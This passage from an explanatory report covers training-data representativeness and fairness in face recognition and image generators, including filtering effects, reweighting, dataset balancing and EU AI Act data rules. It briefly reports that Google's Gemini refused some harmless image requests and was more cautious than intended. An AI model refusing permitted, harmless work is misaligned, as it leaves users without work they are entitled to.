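Proportional sampling leaves the smaller group with three times the error of the larger one and does not give the lowest average error. Replacing 900 of the larger group's images with images of the smaller group raises the larger group's error by about 5% and cuts the smaller group's by more than a quarter. Equal sampling removes the gap, but its average error is about 12% higher than that of proportional sampling.

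Rolf and colleagues prove the general result. The average is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ is the group's share of users. If σ is the same for every group, this is the formula given earlier for rare kinds of request. If the smaller group is harder to learn, it needs still more images. Doubling its σ² in the example raises its best share from 19% to about 27%.

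A developer with money to spend can add images rather than divide a fixed number between groups. With 8,000 more images from the smaller group, both groups in the example would have an error of 0.0105, and neither would be worse off. The companies in the Gender Shades audit may have done something similar, since results improved greatly for darker women without getting worse for lighter men.

### What the experiments found

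Rolf and colleagues tested the model on five datasets by training on many different mixes. In a simple task with pictures of animals and vehicles, the fitted exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the square root in the example. For photographs of skin lesions from patients aged 55 or over, the exponent was only 0.20. Halving that part of the error takes four times as many images with an exponent of 0.5, but 32 times as many with an exponent of 0.20.

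The average error barely changed over a wide range of mixes but rose sharply when either group was nearly absent from the training set. In the picture task, this happened when animals fell below about 10% of the set. Each group's own error changed much more over the same range, so developers can often adjust the mix to lower a small group's error without raising the average much.

Weighting the existing examples helped most when a group was nearly absent, but even then it helped less than a well-chosen mix of examples would have. It made little difference on records from online courses and on income records, and it made the results worse on book reviews. As with the housing association's archive, giving a few examples more weight adds no information about the group.

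The model is less reliable for planning data collection. In one experiment, the researchers drew a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the model and used it to choose the mix for a larger set. On average, the recommended mixes gave better results for the worse-served genre than either equal or proportional sampling. But for a set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot sample.

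More data can also make a model worse if it differs from the cases the model will be used on. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. When the researchers left that source out, the model's score for recognising cancer in images from the other sources rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When a representative dataset is not a fair one

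Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, found that representative training data rarely produced fairer models, contrary to what they had expected. They called a dataset representative if its groups had shares close to a chosen target, and a model fair if it worked equally well for each group. They trained models on records of law students, borrowers, hospital patients and employees, among others, varying each group's share of the data.

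Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no prediction from a single number, and the right answers are noisier for some groups than for others. Borza and colleagues prove that two groups have the same expected error only if

n₀ / n₁ = σ₀² / σ₁²,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples from the groups and σ₀ and σ₁ measure the noise in their answers. Two equally noisy groups need equal numbers of examples. If one group is twice as noisy, it needs four times as many examples as the other, or 80% of the dataset, even if it makes up only 10% of the population. With a population split 90 to 10, a proportional dataset gives equal accuracy only when the majority happens to be three times as noisy. This also explains why methods that choose data for fairness often picked more people from the majority than its share of the population.

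In some datasets, no mix of examples closed the gap between groups. Models that predicted whether patients would recover in intensive care worked better for one ethnic group and one sex at every mix the researchers tried. Age was the only trait for which some mix made the two groups equal. With American income records, each group's share of the examples made little difference unless one group was almost or entirely absent. Letting the model learn more complicated patterns narrowed the gap between men and women and, up to a point, also improved overall accuracy.

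How a developer finds the additional people can also matter. When Borza and colleagues raised a group's share of the data by choosing hospitals where it was common, instead of choosing patients directly, accuracy eventually fell for everyone. Their method corrected the group's shortage but in effect left too few hospitals in the data.

These results are consistent with the Gender Shades audits. In both Rolf's and Borza's experiments, making a nearly absent group reasonably common helped a great deal, but further changes to its share may do little. Borza and colleagues used small models and tables of facts about people, where two people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the networks are already very large, so a shortage of examples is a more plausible cause of the remaining gaps. But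 age, blur and poor lighting can still make some faces harder to match, and then groups with equal numbers of examples will still have different error rates.

### Where the missing faces come from

Developers can reweight or rebalance the web images they already have, as makers of image generators do, but this cannot add faces missing from those images. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs with facial measurements, to help researchers build systems that worked for more kinds of people. IBM took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where the uploaders had chosen Creative Commons licences that allowed reuse.

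Those licences concern copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer. The project was meant to treat people more fairly, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to let anyone measure their faces, and many had no way of knowing about it. Residents of Illinois, where companies need permission to collect face measurements, sued IBM.

Sony took the opposite approach with FHIBE (the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), which it released in November 2025. Sony paid people for photographs of themselves, obtained their informed consent and allowed them to withdraw later. Participants described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their appearance. The set has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Its detailed labels also help researchers explain models' errors. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate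 for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced part of the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles among these people. Buolamwini and Gebru had suspected something similar.

FHIBE shows that a company can collect a varied set of faces with consent, but not that doing so is affordable for training. Sony designed it mainly for testing models. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a widely used training set, MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million images of about 100,000 people, nearly 1,000 times as many images as FHIBE. Collections of this size usually come from the web, and FAS warns that they are hard to check for balance, let alone correct. There is also no agreed list of groups to balance. Black Americans and East Africans may differ in ways that matter to the software,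 and nobody knows whether it works equally well for Koreans and Vietnamese.

A sensible compromise is to spend the budget for obtaining consent on the test set and on the groups with the worst results, where the scaling model implies that each new image helps most. But this would concentrate collection on the people who may have the most reason to distrust it, the risk Chasalow and Levy warned about.

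### Better recognition and better surveillance

Some critics think these gaps should not be filled. *Gender Shades* cites an investigation of American police departments which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run their faces through recognition software. If police already use a system more against one group, making it work better on that group may give police a better tool against them. On this view, being missing from the training data gives people a little protection that they should not give up.

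NIST's results are good evidence against part of this argument. In the 2019 test on police photographs, African American faces had some of the lowest missed-match rates but elevated false-match rates. The software therefore found black people in the police files about as easily as white people, but was more likely to mistake black people who were not in the files for someone who was. Poor training data had not hidden anyone, and innocent people would gain most from fewer false matches. FAS counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026 in which police wrongly arrested someone, usually a black person, after a false face match. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

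The reply is weaker for poor photographs. In the lower-quality pictures taken at border crossings, the systems missed more matches for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Street cameras also take poor pictures, so training on more such images could make these people easier to track. Greater accuracy may also lead police to use the technology more often.

Better data would not have prevented all the wrongful arrests either. Police often set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the matches are. Differences in false-match rates then don't affect how many people the police look at, and the outcome depends on the officer who picks from the list. In Gatlin's case, the police used a grainy picture of a partly covered face and made the arrest without corroborating evidence.

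The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting who may use face recognition, and for what, than for keeping it inaccurate. Companies and regulators have sometimes treated its use and its accuracy as separate questions. In June 2020, after protests against racism in policing, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its software. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until there was a federal law governing it, even though the company had almost closed the gap in the re-audit. American regulators later barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, with more false matches in mainly black and Asian neighbourhoods, but the regulators also objected that Rite Aid had not put safeguards in place before introducing it.

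## Image generators: bias caused by safety filters and bias already in the data

Face recognition datasets had few darker-skinned women because nobody had collected enough photographs of them. Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, can also underrepresent people because developers accidentally remove images of them from the training data while trying to make the model safer. OpenAI did this in 2022 while preparing its generator DALL·E 2, then found a way to undo most of the effect. Bias already in the images has been much harder to correct, partly because people disagree about what unbiased pictures would look like.

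### How DALL·E 2's safety filters removed women

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI did not want the model to generate graphic violence or sexual scenes, so it trained classifiers to find such images and removed them before training. For each category, OpenAI wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and improved the classifier with active learning, which it also used for its moderation classifier.

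To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all harmful images, though most of the images it flagged were harmless. This could not reveal the harmful images that the classifier still missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones. This search could find cases that the moderation classifier's active learning would have reached only by chance.

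OpenAI set the final filter thresholds to remove all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones. It reasoned that it could teach the model something new later with more images, but that making a model forget what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

Losing 5% of such a large dataset would hardly matter if the harmless images in that 5% were a random sample. To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

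OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filters removed images of women more often than images of men. The internet may show women in sexualised ways more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The filters' classifiers may also have been biased. To measure the combined effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions, which the filters had not used. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

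By these figures, the filters lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain why nearly every generated image of a chief executive showed a man. The filters may have removed pictures of women far more often in some categories than in others, or the model may have amplified a modest imbalance in its data.

### Repairing the data with a weak classifier

OpenAI wanted the filtered dataset to have the same proportions as the unfiltered one. Importance weights suited this task unusually well because OpenAI had both datasets. To estimate the weights, it drew equal numbers of images from each dataset and trained another classifier to predict which dataset an image came from.

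Let p_u(x) and p_f(x) be the shares of images like x in the unfiltered and filtered datasets. Because each dataset supplies half the images, Bayes' rule gives

P(unfiltered | x) = p_u(x) / [p_u(x) + p_f(x)] and P(filtered | x) = p_f(x) / [p_u(x) + p_f(x)].

Dividing the first by the second leaves

P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p_u(x) / p_f(x),

which is the importance weight. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

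OpenAI illustrated the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If the dataset starts with 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain.

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

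Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each remaining cat, and the two are level again.

The method fails if the classifier is too good. A classifier that could tell exactly which images the filter removes would give all 75 surviving images the same weight. Each makes up 1/200 of the unfiltered set and 1/75 of the filtered set, so its weight would be 75/200 = 0.375, and cats would still outnumber dogs two to one. The rest of the weight would belong to the removed images, which are no longer in the set. A cruder classifier, which can tell only cats from dogs, shifts the missing dogs' weight to the dogs that remain. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, its model for matching images with captions. A classifier too simple to tell cats from dogs would also be useless, because it would give every image a weight of 1.

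OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the prompts where filtering had increased the bias, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequencies, one slightly below and the other slightly above (OpenAI's post swaps the order of its earlier figures here, so it is unclear which was which). Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

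The method could only return the model to the bias of the original dataset. The unfiltered model also drew mostly male executives, so a perfectly repaired model would do the same. The method also restores the proportion of women in the data but not the variety of pictures. If a filter removes most pictures of women swimming, the weights compensate by giving more influence to pictures of women doing other things. In the same way, the older tenants who used the repairs app had to represent those who did not.

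OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from DALL·E 2's training data. Earlier versions had sometimes copied training images, which could expose private photographs, and the copied images nearly always had many near-duplicates in the dataset. This removed almost a quarter of the data, about five times as much as the safety filters did. Afterwards OpenAI found no copies in a test of 50,000 prompts, and human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures. OpenAI published no word counts to show whom the removal affected.

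According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened the model's broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful images. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. Where a developer can safely loosen its filters, a more precise filter is better than weighting, because it keeps the actual pictures instead of making others count for more. OpenAI could probably do this safely because it also had classifiers to check users' prompts and the finished pictures.

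### Filters for quality and for bad language

Filtering for quality can also remove some groups more than others. Many captions on the web describe their pictures badly, so developers often use CLIP to convert each picture and its caption into embeddings, and keep the pair only if the two are similar enough. DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets, uses this method to keep the best-matching 30% of pairs. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on the LAION datasets, which were similarly filtered.

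*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) compared 12.8 million image-caption pairs before and after applying DataComp's filter. Captions containing "Christian" or words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" were among the least likely to pass. About 48% of English captions passed, compared with at most 35% in any other common language, so English's share of the captions rose from about 36% to about 57%.

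Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face software to estimate the gender of people in about 11,000 images that each showed a single face. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. They call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removed more of a group that was already under-represented. The pattern was not universal. When they estimated race with a different method, pictures of Black people were the most likely to pass the filter, followed by pictures of white people and then Asian people.

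The filter may have been responding to differences between websites rather than to the people shown. If some groups appear more often on sites with careful captions, their pictures will pass more often even if CLIP has no bias. Software also guessed each person's gender and race, and *Gender Shades* showed that such guesses can be badly wrong. Whatever the reason for the differences, the filtered training data will contain fewer pictures of women.

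The CLIP filter also removed most of the sexually explicit captions that DataComp's earlier filter for such material had missed. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found 211 of these captions, of which 11, about 5%, passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would get through in the full dataset of 12.8 billion pairs, and they consider this an underestimate.

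A developer could try OpenAI's weights here as well, but they would work badly for languages in which almost no captions passed the filter, because the few that did would need very large weights.

Text filters have had similar effects. Google trained its T5 language model on C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens of English web text. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

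Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each page used. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They advise developers not to use blocklists, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and why. Several of the moderation classifiers had the same problem with reclaimed slurs.

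These removal rates are shocking, but the blocklist explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished C4. Working backwards from the removal rate, it had made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist. If a developer weighted each surviving page in African American English about 1.6 times as heavily as one in White-aligned English, that would undo the filter's effect, and African American English would still be almost absent. (The exact shares are uncertain, because the model that identified the dialects had learned them from tweets.)

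### Balancing the original data

To correct an imbalance that existed before any filtering, a developer has to choose a new target. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much this helps in models like CLIP, which match pictures with text but do not generate images. Developers use such models to filter data for image generators and to guide their output.

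They distinguish two kinds of bias in a dataset. *Representation bias* is the difference between a group's share of the data and a target share π that the developer has chosen. *Association bias* is the difference between how often a label, such as an occupation, appears with members of a group and how often it appears with everyone else. If there are several groups and labels, the bias is the largest of these differences.

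For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of people, 600 of men and 400 of women. Ninety of the men and ten of the women are pilots. If the target is half men and half women, the representation bias is 10 percentage points. Since 15% of the men and 2.5% of the women are pilots, the association bias is 12.5 points.

The paper's algorithm, called multi-modal moment matching, gives each image a weight q so that two averages over the dataset are close to zero:

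average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the picture shows a man, and y is 1 if it shows a pilot; otherwise each is 0. The first condition makes the weighted share of men equal to π in the whole dataset, and the second makes it equal to π among the pilots. When both hold, a picture of a man is as likely to show a pilot as any other picture in the weighted data.

The algorithm goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the weights so far break a condition, it increases the penalty for breaking that condition, which lowers the weights of images that add to the excess. Otherwise it keeps the weights as equal as it can. With many groups and labels, there may be no set of weights that satisfies every condition, so the algorithm tries to come close to satisfying them but doesn't require it.

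In their experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the weights as each image's chance of staying in the dataset and kept about 90% of the images. The table shows one way to balance the 1,000 photographs by removing some of them.

| | Pilots, before | Pilots, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 10 | 510 | 390 |
| Women | 10 | 10 | 390 | 390 |

Now 2.5% of the men and 2.5% of the women are pilots, and both biases are zero. However, the dataset has lost four-fifths of its pilots. The developer could instead keep them all and give each female pilot nine times the weight of each male pilot, but then what the model learns about female pilots would depend heavily on ten photographs.

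### What 150 models showed

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models on original and balanced data. In one balanced version, they removed the links between gender and occupation. In another, they also removed the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. They did this because a model might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machinery and the rest of the data associates machinery with men.

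Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but its effects on them differed. To measure representation bias, the researchers asked the models to choose between "man" and "woman" for general pictures that mostly gave no reason to prefer either. Balancing the related objects as well helped reduce this bias. The models' preference also depended heavily on the last data used in training, even when that was only the final 10%. A short period of training on balanced data at the end could therefore correct the bias, and returning briefly to the original data could bring it back.

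The link between gender and occupation was harder to weaken. It weakened only in proportion to how long a model had trained on balanced data, whether that training came first or last. Adding the related objects made the result worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. A developer who wants to weaken stereotypes about jobs therefore has good reason to balance the data from the beginning, when changing course is most expensive.

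Balancing the data made models better at classifying images but worse at finding the right caption for an image. The balancing had removed many images of people, which are rare in the standard classification tests but make up more than 40% of a common captioning test.

This drawback disappeared when the researchers used a newer type of model and removed poorly matched pairs of pictures and captions. With these changes, balancing raised the score on the captioning test from 86.0% to 87.1% and on a classification test from 77.0% to 77.5%. They then showed the models a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and asked which was a nurse, a pilot and so on. The table shows the widest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between the chance of choosing the man and the chance of choosing the woman.

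| Source of the test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing helped, but it closed only 12% to 28% of the worst gap. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine balancing with corrections during and after training. Image generators might respond differently, since none of these models generated images.

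The improved version avoided the loss of quality by using a filter for matching captions, like the one Hong and colleagues audited. But balancing by gender and occupation would not correct such a filter's effects on other languages or on gay people.

### Correcting the pictures after training

A developer can also address bias when a user asks for a picture, without changing the training data. In 2022, OpenAI added a technique to DALL·E that took effect when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In its own test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. The test shows that the technique had a large effect, but not that the pictures matched the world's population, because pictures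 more diverse than the population could have done just as well.

ChatGPT rewrote vague prompts before passing them to the image generator DALL·E 3. In early trials, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people. The rewriting sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human traits to nonhuman things. The instructions also raised the score on OpenAI's internal measure of how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines only slightly, from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second model rewrite the prompts again raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left this step out of the first release, partly because it would have made the system slower.

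Google had a much more public failure. In February 2024 it let its Gemini assistant draw people, using Imagen 2. Within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported apparent refusals to draw white people. A common complaint, repeated in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, was that Gemini often played down or ignored white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

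Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two reasons the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or only the prompts.

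The first reason is more instructive for training data. Google had in effect applied one target distribution to every picture of a person, although the right distribution depends on the request. For example, a varied group makes sense for "football players" but is wrong for "German soldiers in 1943". Balancing the training data could cause the same mistake. If a developer removed every link between gender and occupation from the data, the model might also learn less about which jobs were closed to women in the past.

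An image generator can show a wider variety of people without making more historical errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced 4o image generation, the successor to DALL·E 3. OpenAI compared the two on vague prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", and on prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the historical facts determine who should appear.

| Result | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
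|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Vague prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Pictures with the expected people, where history settles it | 92% | 97% |

The newer model was more varied and also more accurate about history. It still drew the same gender all 20 times for more than half of the vague prompts. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to its post-training data. (DALL·E 3's early users had received mostly women, whereas this test produced mostly men. Different prompts could explain the contrast, since the test included many occupations.)

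Users can also ask for diversity themselves, with unpredictable results. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested such instructions on pictures of five occupations. The pictures from Google's Imagen 4.0 and a version of Stable Diffusion became much more varied. Those from DALL·E 3 changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected so far that its pictures became uniform again.

### Should pictures match the world, the request or an ideal?

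When a request makes clear who should appear, nearly everyone, including Google and OpenAI, agrees that the generator should follow it. But a request for "a doctor" doesn't specify gender, so the developer has to choose a default, and leaving the model unchanged amounts to choosing the imbalance in its data.

One option is to match the real world. Someone illustrating an article about nurses may well want pictures that look like the profession, and outsiders can check the pictures against official statistics, which the developer did not invent. But the developer has to decide which part of the world to match. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared pictures of 20 occupations with the American workforce and found that the right figure was sometimes unclear even within one country. About 29% of American janitors are women, compared with 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the paper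 used 46% for "cleaner". The right figure for "scientist" could be anything from about 20% for physicists to 75% for psychologists.

Matching real proportions also raises a moral objection. Only 16% of American engineers are women, partly because women were excluded in the past, and a generator that matched this figure would show a man five times out of six. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotyped pictures influence what people believe. On this view, a developer should make the generator show men and women equally often to avoid reinforcing the pattern. Others argue that a company with millions of users should not quietly replace the facts with its own idea of how society ought to be. The Gemini pictures strengthened that argument, although Google said it had never intended them.

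OpenAI has not fully committed itself. It says that there is no single correct balance, and that its choices may not match the population of any particular place. Eventually it wants the default to depend on the user's location. But the measures it uses to track progress favour equal shares. One is Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of women. It is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the two are equal. A generator that drew exactly the real share of women engineers, 16%, would score 0.63. One that drew half women would score 1, so OpenAI's measure would rate it as better.

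Gupta and Brown's results show that the choice of standard can change which model looks fairest. They generated 2,000 pictures with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion and had software classify the people as men or women. The table's third column gives the average distance from an equal split, and the fourth gives how far women's share of the people pictured fell below their share of the workforce, both in percentage points.

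| Version | Men | Distance from 50/50 | Women's shortfall against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

The oldest version was about as good as the newest when compared with an equal split of men and women, but the newest was clearly the closest to the actual workforce, because it drew more women in jobs that women mostly do. The newest version drew only 2% of pilots as women, compared with 12% to 20% for earlier versions, which Gupta and Brown count as a step backwards. Women are 9% of American pilots, so most of the earlier versions were too high by about as much as the newest was too low.

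For most of the 20 occupations, though, it makes little practical difference whether a generator should match the workforce or draw men and women equally. Women's share of the American workforce averages about 50% across the 20 occupations, so a generator that matched each one exactly would also draw about equal numbers of men and women overall. The four versions drew 76.4% men. At most 18% of their pictures of scientists showed women, which is too few by either standard. A developer could improve these models a great deal before having to choose between the two standards.

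Users' opinions do not provide a simple standard either. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's ratings of bias in pictures from five generators and found that the ratings agreed only partly with the usual measures.

Some newer commercial models also fail by any standard. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that specified only a person, and generated 1,600 pictures with each model. Software classified about 96% of the people from both models as white. Google's model drew 93.7% women, while OpenAI's drew 70.6% men. Pooling the pictures would have hidden these large, opposite biases, because the combined set was 61.5% women.

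Small changes in wording had a large effect on OpenAI's model, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% for "someone". The software classified no one as Black in 1,600 pictures from Google's model, two years after the company paused Gemini for the opposite fault. Google may have weakened its earlier correction, but the test can't show whether it did. Balestrio used the companies' developer interfaces, which may not rewrite prompts as the consumer apps do.

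OpenAI has since stopped including such figures in its main safety documents for image generators. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, gives measurements by gender or race. Both mainly cover whether the models produce harmful pictures. OpenAI still uses safety classifiers to filter the training data, but it has not published word counts like those from 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether the current filters remove more images of women than of men.

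## The European Union's AI Act: representative data and the use of sensitive records

OpenAI and Google chose for themselves which people their image generators should draw, but the European Union now regulates that choice for some other systems. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

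Article 10 of the Act sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added Article 4a to the Act in July 2026, which lets developers use sensitive personal data to look for bias.

### What Article 10 requires

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Given the system's intended purpose, data for training and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the people or groups on whom customers will use the system, and the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Several datasets can meet these requirements together even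 if none does so alone.

Developers must also consider what they assume the data measure and represent, and look for gaps. They must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

Suppose a company sells Belgian hospitals a tool that scores applications for nursing jobs. The company has 20,000 old applications to Dutch hospitals, with a record of who got an interview. Article 10 indicates that the target distribution should be the applicants being scored, rather than the recruiters using the tool. The setting matters too, because Belgian nurses have different diplomas and many apply in French. If the Dutch archive contains no French applications, no weighting could make it representative, and the company would have to collect some.

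Article 10 doesn't specify which nurses the data should represent. The company could match its data to the nurses who apply to these hospitals now, or to all the nurses who are qualified to apply. The two groups will differ if some nurses have stopped applying to hospitals that used to turn them away.

Training data can have the right mix of applicants and still record unfair decisions. If recruiters used to reject older nurses, a tool trained on those decisions would learn to do the same. The duty to look for bias covers this problem, with particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If a hospital interviews only the nurses whom the tool scores highly, it will never learn how the others would have done, and the next training set will lack that information.

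### What "sufficiently" leaves undefined

The article gives no number for "sufficiently representative", no list of groups and no choice between reflection and coverage. (China's standard for training data, by contrast, sets numerical limits.) The choice between reflection and coverage has large consequences for small groups. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a particular ethnic minority. A proportional test set of 2,000 applications would contain 20 of theirs. If the tool shortlists 20% of applicants in general, the standard error of its measured rate for this minority would be about

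√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points. The company could find that the tool had shortlisted only 10% of the minority and still be unable to rule out chance. Its test set would reflect the applicants almost perfectly and be nearly useless for the bias check that the same article requires. A developer who takes both duties seriously will therefore want coverage, at least in the test data.

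Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a developer follows an official European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the developer has to defend its own reading of "sufficiently". The standards are late, however. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed their absence among the obstacles to applying the Act, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union cited the delay as a reason for amending the Act in July 2026. The Commission has also planned guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements.

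### Measuring bias without sensitive data

The company can't compare its tool's scores for different ethnic groups unless it knows, or can guess, the applicants' ethnicity. European law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, among others, as *special categories of personal data*. It forbids organisations to process such data in principle and allows only narrow exceptions. (Age and sex are not on the list, so the company can check for bias by age or sex under the ordinary rules for personal data.)

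One way round the problem is to guess applicants' ethnicity from their names, but wrong guesses hide bias. Suppose that 10% of applicants belong to ethnic minorities, and that the tool shortlists 10% of them and 20% of everyone else. If the software labels 70% of the minority applicants correctly and wrongly labels 10% of the others as minority, fewer than half of the people it labels as minority really are. The company would then measure shortlisting rates of 15.6% for the people labelled as minority and 19.6% for the rest, a gap of four percentage points instead of the true ten. A guess about a named person's ethnicity may also count as sensitive data.

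The company could also change the names on applications and see whether the scores change, much as OpenAI's testers could swap the group mentioned in a sentence. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions a similar check of whether a screening model ranks CVs differently depending on the race their names suggest. This test works on invented applications, so it needs no sensitive records. However, it shows only how the tool treats names, and the tool might also mark down foreign diplomas or certain postcodes, which are more common in some groups than in others.

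Bias related to health is even harder to check for, because few people mention an illness in an application, though a long illness can leave a gap in a career. To find out whether the tool penalises people who have been ill, the company needs to know what their applications look like, and it can learn this reliably only from them.

### The six conditions of Article 4a

Article 4a(1) allows developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary for the bias checks in Article 10. Ordinary data protection law still applies. The developer must also meet six conditions, which would affect the nursing company as follows.

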